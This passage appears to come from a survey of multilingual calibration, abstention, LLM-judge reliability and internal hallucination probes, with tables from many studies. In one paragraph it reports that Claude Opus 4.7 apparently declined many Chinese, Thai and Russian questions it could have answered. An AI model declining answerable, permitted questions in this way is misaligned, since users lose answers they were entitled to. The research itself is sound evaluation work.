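The combined results suggest that answering in the language relevant to each question has a small advantage over using English. With every question in English, Llama's ECE was 12.2% and its AUROC was 0.73. When the model first identified the relevant language and then answered in it, ECE was 10.3% and AUROC was 0.77. Using any one of the other four languages for every question gave an ECE between 20.5% and 40.7%.

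KoLasSimpleQA covers more languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. For each language, it uses the 400 Wikipedia articles available in the most other languages for general knowledge, and 400 random articles available in no other language for language-specific knowledge. GPT-4o wrote short questions from the articles and translated them into English, and native speakers checked the originals. This left 1,306 general and 841 language-specific questions.

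The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for six of the 12 models, and non-hallucination rates calculated from the average shares of wrong and unattempted answers in the original languages.

| Model | ECE, general: original / English | ECE, language-specific: original / English | Non-hallucination rate: general / language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% / 4% | 43% / 42% | 7% / 29% |
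| o1-mini | 10% / 7% | 48% / 46% | 19% / 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% / 11% | 63% / 53% | 1% / 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% / 4% | 57% / 42% | 3% / 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15% / 5% | 62% / 61% | 5% / 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% / 4% | 33% / 34% | 5% / 3% |
| Average of all 12 | 13% / 6% | 50% / 48% | – |

The choice of questions affected calibration far more than the language did. In the original languages, average ECE was 37 points higher on language-specific questions than on general ones. Switching from English to the original language raised it by 7 points on general questions and by 2 or 3 on language-specific ones.

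All 12 models were better calibrated in English on the general questions. Mistranslation probably doesn't explain this, because the English version is the translation here, and translation errors should have made English look worse. The result supports the finding of an English advantage on parallel tests.

On language-specific questions, the English advantage comes almost entirely from the two Llama models. Without them the advantage averages about half a point, and four of the 12 models were better calibrated in the original language.

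The 37-point jump may not be due to language alone, because the language-specific articles are also more obscure. The general articles are about some of the most widely covered subjects in the world, while the language-specific ones were drawn at random from articles that exist in only one language. GPT-4o's F-score fell from 90% to 38%. A similar jump might appear within English between famous and obscure subjects.

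The language-specific questions also differ between languages. GPT-4o answered 52% of the Vietnamese ones correctly but only 21% of the Russian ones. One Vietnamese question asks which city a commune belongs to, while a Russian one asks which mountain range a minor ridge branches off from. The Russian set has just 57 questions, so GPT-4o's score on it has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Topic also affected abstention when the language stayed the same. Even though the prompt asked for their "best guess", 10 of the 12 models had a higher non-hallucination rate on language-specific questions, and GPT-4o's rate quadrupled. A study that compared general questions in English with local questions in Korean could therefore find GPT-4o more cautious in Korean only because of the topics.

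### Overconfidence on hard local questions

The highest calibration errors come from locally sourced tests. *KoSimpleQA* has 938 questions that people wrote in Korean about Korean culture, history and entertainment. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 56% to 92% across the open-weight models it tested, and models often gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of nearly 100%.

Most of the variation in ECE between related models comes from accuracy. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about equal to its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, Gemma 3 averaged between 98% and 99% confidence at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its ECE fell from 92% to 70% because its accuracy rose from 7% to 28%. When a model is almost always certain, ECE mainly measures how hard the questions are.

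He and colleagues also found overconfidence in Chinese. Whenever a model stated more than 50% confidence, its accuracy was lower than its stated confidence, and this was true of every model they checked. Larger models were better calibrated. But most of the questions are not about China, and only 323 of the 3,000 concern Chinese culture. GPT-4o's F-score was 39% on those 323 questions and 60% on the whole test. Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 62% on the Chinese culture questions and 65% on the whole test.

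Both tests also keep only questions that at least one of four strong models answers wrongly. In the Chinese test, this removed 37% of the candidates. Such a filter can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If the filter removes 500 of the questions it gets right and 50 of those it gets wrong, the model has 300 right answers out of 450, or 67%, which is 13 points below its confidence. If the filter were stricter in Korean than in English, a model equally well calibrated in both languages would therefore look more overconfident in Korean.

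*MSQA* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. The ECE of the models' stated confidence ranged from 34% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Qwen3-Next. When their stated confidence was above 90%, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, is harder to interpret. The model answered 68% of the questions correctly in the main test, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 32 points, but its ECE was 39%. Either the prompt asking for confidence lowered its accuracy, or some of the error is underconfidence.

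Chen and colleagues give one ECE per model, so their results can't show in which languages stated confidence is least reliable. They report F-scores by language, but warn that the Thai and Portuguese questions tend to be easier and the Japanese ones harder. GPT-5.5 has an F-score of 59% in Thai and 48% in Japanese, but this is therefore weak evidence that it knows more about Thailand than about Japan.

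Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem, and one such comparison suggests that abstention differs greatly between languages. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the F-score rose in Korean (56% to 63%) and Indonesian (49% to 61%) but fell in Chinese (44% to 11%), Thai (51% to 17%) and Russian (59% to 31%). The share of all questions that the model declined rose from 18% to 39%.

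An F-score of 11% means that Opus 4.7 answered at most 11% of the Chinese questions correctly, while Opus 4.6 must have answered at least 28% correctly. The newer model probably didn't lose that much knowledge in Chinese while improving in Korean. More likely, it declined many Chinese, Thai and Russian questions that it could have answered. Chen and colleagues don't report abstention by language, and they count incomplete replies together with refusals, so a technical fault could also explain the drop.

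### Is the local language the better one to ask in?

If a model learned about Korea mostly from Korean text, it should answer questions about Korea better in Korean. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested this idea in 30 languages besides English, asking local questions both in the original language and in human translations into English. Eight of the 11 models scored higher in the original language on average. The difference was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1 model, and 3 for GPT-4o.

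Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point difference is probably an artefact of the scoring. An answer had to match the reference word for word, and chat models often strayed from the required format, especially in English.

The language in which a model answers most accurately also depends on where the model comes from. On *KoSimpleQA*, HCX SEED-14B, from the Korean company Naver, answered 31.6% of the questions correctly in Korean and 8.5% in English, using a machine translation that a person had checked once. Qwen3-32B, from China, answered 10.5% correctly in Korean and 14.5% in English.

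HCX SEED also declined 44.9% of the questions in English but only 6.1% in Korean, so its non-hallucination rate was 49% in English and 9% in Korean. When the model reasoned before answering, it declined less than 1% of the English questions and answered 15.3% correctly, so it had been declining some questions it could answer.

*Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IndicQuest, a set of 200 questions in English and 19 Indic languages, and found that they often did better in English, even on Indian topics. A Llama model rated the factual accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Gemma 2 9B averaged 3.69 in English, 3.45 in Hindi and 1.66 in Manipuri. GPT-4o correctly dated the founding of the Bahmani Sultanate, a medieval kingdom in southern India, to 1347 when asked in English, but gave 1431 in Marathi.

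GPT-4o scored slightly higher in Hindi (4.32) than in English (4.24), although Rohera and colleagues write that English outperformed every Indic language. The published scores for Odia and Urdu are identical for every model and every measure, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The questions cover local topics, but their developers wrote them in English and then translated them, which favours English.

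These results may be compatible with those of Xue and colleagues. All the languages in MLINGCONF have plenty of training text. The lowest IndicQuest scores, however, are in languages such as Manipuri and Sindhi, in which a small model may struggle to understand the question. English can also help models answer questions that native speakers wrote. In a control experiment on MSQA, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1% to 25.5%, although a search found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

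Of these comparisons, only those in MLINGCONF and KoLasSimpleQA measured confidence in both languages, so the others don't show which language gives better calibrated answers.

### What a sound design would include

A sound study would use questions written in each language and questions written in English, and ask both sets in both languages. Suppose a model's ECE is $\lambda$ points higher in Korean than in English, and translation adds $\tau$ points in either direction. The measured difference between Korean and English is then

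$$\lambda - \tau \ \text{ for Korean questions}, \qquad \lambda + \tau \ \text{ for English questions}$$

The average of the two is $\lambda$, the effect of the language without the effect of translation. A study that only uses questions translated from English measures $\lambda + \tau$ and attributes the whole sum to the language.

This design alone can't distinguish translation damage from a real advantage of the matching language, because both make models do better on each set of questions in its original language. The advantage that Hupkes and Bogoychev found may be partly a translation effect. One check would be to translate Korean questions into English and back, then compare a model's results on the retranslated and original versions. If the model does almost as well on the retranslated questions, translation explains little of the difference.

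Averages over many languages can hide differences between translated and local questions. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced local questions with ones translated from English, no model's average score changed by more than 4 points, but scores in single languages changed by up to 22. This is another reason to report each language separately, with several hundred questions in each. Any filter for difficulty should apply the same rule in every language and use models that the study doesn't test.

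The grader also needs checking in each language. One factorial study from 2026 checked both its grader and its translations this way. On MSQA, people agreed with the automated grader on 95.5% to 100% of answers, with the lowest rate in Malay and the highest in Thai. But they checked only whether a reply contained the right answer, not whether the grader distinguished refusals from false answers. Studies also need a common definition of abstention. *KoSimpleQA* counts a reply that falsely claims no record exists as wrong, whereas other tests might count it as a refusal.

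MultiLoKo already has most of the necessary questions, with 500 written in each of 31 languages and human translations between English and the other 30 in both directions. Testing current models on these questions, with a confidence stated for each answer and the option to decline, would provide much of the missing evidence.

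## Does the language of the question, the answer or the reasoning matter most?

In a test of a model's confidence, the question, the reasoning, the answer and the instruction to judge that answer can each be in a different language. For example, a user might ask a question in Hindi, the model might reason in English and answer in Hindi, and the developer might then ask it in English whether its answer is correct. Most studies change all of these languages together, so a gap between "English" and "Hindi" could come from any of them. Separating them matters because a developer can't choose the language a user writes in, but can often choose the language of the reasoning and of the instruction.

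### Varying three languages separately

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the question, answer and verifier languages. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The models answered without reasoning first, so the study did not test the effect of the reasoning language.

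There were 960 questions from each of three sources: the MMMLU exam, a trivia test called TriviaQA, and LSQA, a new set with 160 questions about the culture of each language, modelled on MLINGCONF. Each model received every question in all six languages, and each time the prompt requested an answer in one of the six. That gave 36 answers per question. The model then saw each answer again, with an instruction in each of the six languages asking whether it was correct, "True" or "False". The confidence was a form of P(True):

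$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for each word before conversion to a probability. In all, the ten models produced about a million answers and 6.2 million confidence scores. Since the answer stays the same under all six instructions, the language of the instruction can change confidence but not accuracy.

Which language mattered most for accuracy depended on the test. On MMMLU, the language of the question mattered most. Models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, while the language requested for the answer made a difference of at most 2.6 points. The requested language had so little effect partly because models start an MMMLU answer with an option letter, before writing anything in that language.

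On LSQA, accuracy was highest when both the question and the answer were in the language of the culture concerned.

| LSQA: languages of question and answer | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the culture's language | 60.8% | 0.80 | 26.4% |
| Only the answer in the culture's language | 55.4% | 0.80 | 25.7% |
| Only the question in the culture's language | 54.9% | 0.78 | 26.1% |
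| Both in the same other language | 51.4% | 0.82 | 28.5% |
| In two different other languages | 48.5% | 0.79 | 27.0% |

Results varied widely around these averages. After adjusting for the models' general performance in each language, using the culture's own language for both added 17 to 19 points on Korean and Hindi questions, about 10 on Chinese and Japanese ones and 5 on French ones, but subtracted 5 on English ones.

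On TriviaQA, the language of the question and the language of the answer both mattered, but the models often did not answer in the requested language. Human reviewers found that only 61% of a sample of answers from all three tests were in the requested language, and only 34% of those that should have been in English. When Yeom and colleagues kept only the answers in the requested language, the advantage of an English question fell from 21 to 15 points where the answer was also in English, and the advantage of answering an English question in English rose from 18 to 21 points. A study that records only the requested language may therefore attribute an effect of the answer's language to the question's language.

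Answering in the same language as the question or the instruction raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA, and by much less on MMMLU. The gains are not additive. On LSQA, the two kinds of match raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.028 separately, but using one language for the question, instruction and answer raised it by only 0.026.

Neither match improved calibration on LSQA or TriviaQA. Calibration was poor, with an average ECE of 27% to 37% on the three tests. But writing the instruction in the language of the question lowered ECE on TriviaQA in eight of the ten models.

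### Changing only the instruction

Changing only the language of the instruction moved average ECE by up to 4 points. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three tests, and Korean or Chinese ones the highest. The shift is small compared with the total error, but it can change how the models rank. When Yeom and colleagues switched the instruction from English to the other languages, Llama 3.2 3B fell from second to ninth of the ten models on ECE.

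Confidence in a single answer can change far more. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London occurred, correctly answered in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its confidence in that answer was 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese, 0.0001 in Chinese and practically zero in Hindi. A system that withheld answers below 50% confidence would give this one only with the English or French instruction. The range was the widest among the 109 answers that the researchers compared. For an answer about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, confidence was at least 0.999 with all six instructions.

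Some of this effect may come from the test itself. Every instruction kept the words "True" and "False" in English, because most of the models split the translated words into several tokens and the method uses only the first token. A model given a Hindi instruction might put most of its probability on a Hindi word, and the score would then compare two English words that the model was unlikely to write.

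P(True) is also sensitive to formatting. Qwen3-8B uses slightly different markers around a prompt depending on whether its reasoning mode is on. Turning that mode on for the instruction, without letting the model reason, lowered its ECE on LSQA from 23.6% to 14.3%, a drop more than twice the largest average effect of the instruction's language. But its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the scores with the better ECE were nearly useless for finding wrong answers.

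### When the judge is wrong

Yeom and colleagues first graded all the answers with M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model built to grade other models' output. On MMMLU it was much too lenient. It marked 66% of a sample as correct, compared with 38% for the human reviewers, and accepted 55 answers that gave the wrong option. The researchers therefore graded MMMLU by option letter instead. The model's grades would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

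Leniency alone shrinks a gap. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones in both languages, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

The sample implies that the judge accepted about 97% of the answers the reviewers marked correct and 47% of those they marked incorrect. If these rates were the same for both languages, the gap would halve to about 10 points. It shrank to 3.8, so the judge was probably more lenient with answers to Hindi questions than with answers to English ones.

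The 19.8-point gap is an upper bound. Reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English MMMLU questions but in as many as 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi, mostly mistranslated or corrupted options, such as fractions turned into dates. If models had to guess on an extra third of the Hindi questions, their accuracy would fall by about 12 points. Not every defect would force a model to guess, and 24 questions is a small sample. But Zhou and colleagues also used MMMLU, so faulty options may account for part of the gaps they found.

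A biased judge also distorts calibration scores, because ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all compare the model's confidence with whether the judge marked each answer correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in English and 100 in Hindi, all at 80% confidence, and gets 80 and 50 right. Its ECE is 0 in English and 30% in Hindi. If the judge grades English perfectly but accepts half of the wrong Hindi answers, it will count 75 Hindi answers as correct, and the measured Hindi ECE will fall to 5%. The model will then look almost as well calibrated in Hindi as in English, even though only half of its Hindi answers are right.

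A strict judge has the opposite effect. On LSQA, the judge M-Prometheus accepted the same share of answers as the reviewers when the prompt requested English, but a share 14 points lower than theirs when the prompt requested Hindi. This would add 14 points to the Hindi ECE of a model that is overconfident at every confidence level. The estimate is based on about 50 answers per language, so it could be off by about 10 points.

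Grading errors unrelated to confidence also pull AUROC toward 0.5, which casts doubt on the gain reported above from matching the answer's language to the question's. On the two free-text tests, the judge agreed with reviewers on 91.5% of answers in the same language as the question but only 84.5% of the others. If half the answers are right and the judge's errors are random, a difference of this size lowers AUROC by about 0.05, which is more than the whole gain. The gain from matching the answer's language to the instruction's is more secure, because it comes from comparing the same answers with the same grades.

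Other LLM judges are also inconsistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, as judges of parallel answers in up to 25 languages. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages, and neither larger size nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

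Kappa makes some of these judges look worse than they were. All the answers were reference answers, so a perfect judge would accept every one, and kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On questions about short passages, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, but together these figures imply about 96% agreement between any two languages. The results for mathematics are more worrying, since GPT-4o accepted only 85% of the correct answers and Aya Expanse 56%. A test without wrong answers also can't reveal leniency, the fault that nearly hid the gap in Hindi.

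Researchers often don't check for such faults. Some of the papers covered in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) relied on a judge validated only in English, and others pooled the languages when measuring agreement. The choice of automatic grading method matters even within one language, because common methods disagree substantially, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*.

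### Reasoning in English

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often in English whatever the language of the question. This can affect confidence as well as accuracy. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable. If confidence depends on how well a model explores alternatives while reasoning, then clumsy reasoning in Swahili could make that confidence less reliable.

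*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, using two sets of multiple-choice questions and no automated judge. Prompting the models to reason in English, while leaving the questions in their original languages, closed the gap in the quality of uncertainty estimates between low- and high-resource languages. The language a model reasoned in therefore mattered more for reliable confidence than the language of the question.

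Probability-based methods of measuring confidence worked best in smaller models, while asking the model to state its confidence worked best in larger ones. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated, but they tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The two results are compatible if stated confidence becomes useful only in larger models, or only after long reasoning. Alfarano and colleagues also analyse how to choose a threshold for abstaining in each setting.

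### Do models understand the question?

Alfarano and colleagues infer that models mostly understand questions in low-resource languages and that their main difficulty is writing in those languages. This is plausible, since reasoning in English shouldn't help much if a model has misunderstood the question. But direct tests of comprehension suggest otherwise, at least for smaller models.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models that already reason mainly in English. They inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. The translation should have made little difference if the model had understood the original question.

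| Qwen3-4B, accuracy | English | German | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | 96.5% | 88.0% | 83.2% | 69.9% | 29.3% |
| With English translation | 95.2% | 89.6% | 94.4% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Science questions | 77.0% | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| With English translation | 78.5% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 73.5% |

Translation removed most of the gap in Swahili, so the model had been misunderstanding the problem. In one example, it wrote that the question was confusing and then ignored a condition about a bad orange. Models also reasoned better in the languages they translated better into English (a correlation of 0.95).

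Kang and colleagues also tested generation by taking the answer from the English reasoning instead of the final reply. This raised accuracy on easy mathematics in Swahili only from 29.3% to 31.7%. But giving a number or letter as the final answer requires hardly any Swahili, so this is weak evidence about longer answers. The comparison also doesn't test whether reasoning in Swahili would have been worse, which is what Alfarano and colleagues mean by a generation problem.

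The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A model can have good uncertainty estimates even if it misunderstands many questions, as long as it gives those answers lower confidence. Suppose a model misunderstands 40 of 100 Swahili questions, gets them wrong and gives those answers 25% confidence. It gets the other 60 right at 90% confidence. Its AUROC is then 1, the highest possible score in any language, although it understands only 60% of the questions.

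Low average token probability identified some of Qwen3-4B's misunderstandings. On the easy mathematics problems, its balanced accuracy was 78%, where chance is 50%. Kang and colleagues got 66% by guessing from each language's failure rate. Asking the model whether it had understood did worse, at 62%. On the science questions, token probability scored 64%, compared with 55% for guessing by language.

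Errors in larger models also suggest difficulty understanding the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave when it reasoned in English about school mathematics problems. Mistranslation of the question caused 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On a harder science test, the shares were closer, at 44% and 33%. Reasoning in English was still more accurate overall. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to classify the errors and also compared its classifications with human ones.

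The best evidence for a generation problem comes from word translation, a simpler task. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, translate single words between 108 pairs of languages, and decoded what each intermediate layer would have produced. Often a middle layer had the right meaning in English or another well-supported language, but the last layers failed to turn it into the target language. This accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The test of the middle layers was lenient, since it counted a correct word from any of them in any language except the source. When the original word was in a low-resource language, the main problem was comprehension instead.

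A low-resource language can therefore cause problems both when the model reads the question and when it responds, and which matters more probably depends on the model. Comprehension seems to matter less in larger models. On easy mathematics, the translation raised average accuracy relative to the best language only from 91% to 94% for gpt-oss-20b, but from 82% to 95% for Qwen3-4B.

### Users who can't read the reasoning

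When a model reasons in English, people who don't read English can't see signs that its answer may be wrong, such as the remark "This is confusing" or a dropped condition. A Swahili speaker who can't read the reasoning, for example, sees only the final reply, which may contain no trace of the problem. Misreadings are most common in the languages whose speakers are less likely to be able to check for them. The model may also lose a question's intent or nuance when it translates the question internally, a risk that *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes.

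A user could instead ask the model to reason in their own language, but models often don't, and accuracy tends to fall when they do. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on competition mathematics in 11 languages. When simply asked to reason in a specified language, the model did so 46% of the time. Starting its reasoning with a sentence in that language raised this to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On school mathematics, accuracy was about the same (70% before and 72% after), so the loss of accuracy may be small for easy questions.

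Developers have since trained some models, such as Magistral Small and Command A+, to reason in the user's language. Qi and colleagues measured only accuracy and the language of the reasoning, not whether a model's confidence is as reliable when it reasons in the user's language as when it reasons in English.

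## Does the model register its ignorance internally in every language?

Asked in English or German for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answers Mertzon. In Hindi it answers Albemarle, and in Bengali Harbor Beach. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce the question of whether anything inside the model marks the Bengali answer as doubtful.

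If a model's internal state registers that it doesn't know an answer in a given language, a developer could in principle detect the error, or train the model to express uncertainty, without teaching it the missing fact. Without such a signal, the model has no uncertainty to express. The confidence measures in the earlier sections mostly come from a model's output, while probes use its internal activations.

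### How researchers train and test a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 to 95 of them in the models discussed here. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe turns one hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top h + b)$$

Here $v$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers ask the model many questions, save a hidden state for each, and label each answer right or wrong. They then choose the $v$ and $b$ that best predict the labels, without changing the language model, and test the probe on questions not used in training.

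*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) follows a typical procedure, training a separate probe for every combination of model, language, layer and token position. It also tests zero-shot transfer by training probes on Hindi or English and testing them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Training and testing a probe in the same language shows whether a signal exists in that language, while testing it in a different language shows whether the signal takes the same form in both.

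A high probe score does not prove that a model registers its own ignorance. If most of the model's wrong answers concern small American counties, the probe can score well just by recognising questions about them. Even if the probe does detect a signal of doubt, that signal may not influence what the model writes.

### Detecting false premises in eight languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, used probes to detect questions with a false premise, a simple kind of unanswerable question. An example is "When did Google release ChatGPT?", whose answerable counterpart is "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" Annotators wrote counterparts like this for an existing English question set, GPT-4o translated the questions into seven Asian languages, and linguists checked the translations. The probes used the hidden state of the question's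 last token, so they predicted whether the question was answerable before the model had written anything.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the pattern was similar in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Probes transferred between languages worst in the bottom layers and best in the middle to upper-middle ones, such as the 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, before transfer weakened again in the final layers. Zhou and colleagues also found the best calibrated confidence in intermediate layers. The usual explanation is that the early layers process the words of a particular language, the last layers prepare the next word in it, and the layers in between represent meaning in a form that languages largely share.

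Even in the layer where transfer worked best, a probe trained on English to detect false premises fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. Half the questions have a false premise, so guessing would score 50%, and the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Probes trained on Khmer were more consistent across languages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features that reveal a false premise in Khmer also exist in English, and that English has others that Khmer lacks.

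Some of the drop in Khmer can be undone without any labelled Khmer questions. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to align the hidden states of a target language, here Khmer, with those of the source language on which the probe was trained. Mean shifting moves every Khmer hidden state $x$ by the difference between the two languages' averages:

$$x' = x + \mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}}$$

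With a linear probe, mean shifting adds the same amount, $v^\top(\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}})$, to the score of every Khmer question before $\sigma$ is applied. This changes the questions' positions relative to the cut-off but not their ranking. Where mean shifting raises accuracy, the signal was therefore already present and the cut-off was in the wrong place.

In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised accuracy from 53% to 76% in the fourth layer, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% in the 18th. It worked about as well when the averages came from unrelated questions in each language as when they came from translated questions.

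Linear projection is more flexible. It looks for a matrix $W$ that maps the target language's hidden states as closely as possible onto the source language's:

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \lVert X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}} W \rVert_F^2, \qquad x' = xW$$

Corresponding rows of $X_{\text{source}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$ are the hidden states for the same question in the two languages, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden states as well as match them up, so it can also correct the ranking. A few hundred translated pairs were enough to close nearly all of the gap between probes trained in the same language and probes trained in another. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best results were 88% in Khmer and 87% in Lao, both with a probe trained in another language. These are the best of many combinations of layer and source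 language, so they may slightly overstate performance.

Unexpectedly, a probe trained on Khmer did better on English questions projected into the Khmer space than on Khmer questions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the projection removes irrelevant detail from the English hidden states. Another possible explanation is that the model processes the English questions better, and some of this advantage remains after the projection.

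### Detection and accuracy in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu

Datta and colleagues looked for signs that the model's own answer was wrong, rather than signs that the question had a false premise. They tested four Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of about 2,500 short questions asked for the capital of a place, the country it is in or its official language. Two more sets came from a four-option multiple-choice exam, which had no Urdu version.

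They compared three detectors. One is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, more flexible than the linear probe, that reads the final layer at the first token of the answer. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, sample 20 answers and measure how far they agree, in wording or in meaning. The table averages the four models' results on capitals. The neural network results in the table use activations from the fully connected part of the layer, and a version that reads the attention part gave similar results.

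| Questions about capitals | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, internal detector trained in the same language | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, internal detector trained in all five languages | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal detector trained in English | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
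| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Accuracy in Bengali was just over a third of its English level, but a detector trained in Bengali separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the English one. On questions about official languages, the same-language detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.86 in the four other languages, against 0.83 in English. So for short factual questions, the model does seem to register its ignorance internally in every language.

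Datta and colleagues stress that accuracy often fell several times further than AUROC. That comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because a detector that does no better than chance still scores 0.5, not zero. In Urdu, accuracy on capitals fell by 51 points and AUROC by 9, a ratio of nearly six. As a share of the largest possible drop, accuracy fell by 66% and AUROC by 31%, which is still a clear difference, but the ratio is only about two.

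The difference disappears on the exam questions. From English to Bengali, accuracy on the humanities questions fell from 66% to 42%, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.62. Both lost 59% of their margin above chance. Lucky guesses may again account for some of this.

The detectors for short answers may also have relied partly on which answer the model was about to give, not only on its uncertainty. The final layer at the start of the answer largely determines the next word, so a detector using that layer has information about the coming answer. If "United States" is usually right and "Mexico" usually wrong, the detector can learn to predict correctness from the answer alone. Datta and colleagues removed one extreme case by dropping questions about continents, more than half of which had the answer "Antarctica", but they didn't test whether their detectors relied on the answer itself.

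The grading probably made detection look worse outside English. The grading rule counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer letter for letter. For questions about capital cities, a human reader agreed with this rule on 90% of English answers but only 80% to 82% of answers in other languages, mostly because the rule rejected correct names with a different spelling. Such labeling errors lower measured accuracy and usually pull AUROC toward 0.5.

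### Does a detector trained in one language work in another?

Detectors trained in English performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages together recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so a single detector can work in all five if it is trained on labelled examples from each.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained linear probes on French and tested them on five other languages, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The questions were open-ended, some from MKQA and others from an exam with the options removed. Instead of picking one layer, the probe learns a weighted average of all $L$ layers:

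$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and sum to one. The table gives the AUROC of the French-trained probe applied at the last token of the answer. The last row compares this probe with one trained in the target language, averaged over the four tests.

| French-trained probe | French | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
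|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MKQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, exam questions | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, MKQA | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, exam questions | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average shortfall | – | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

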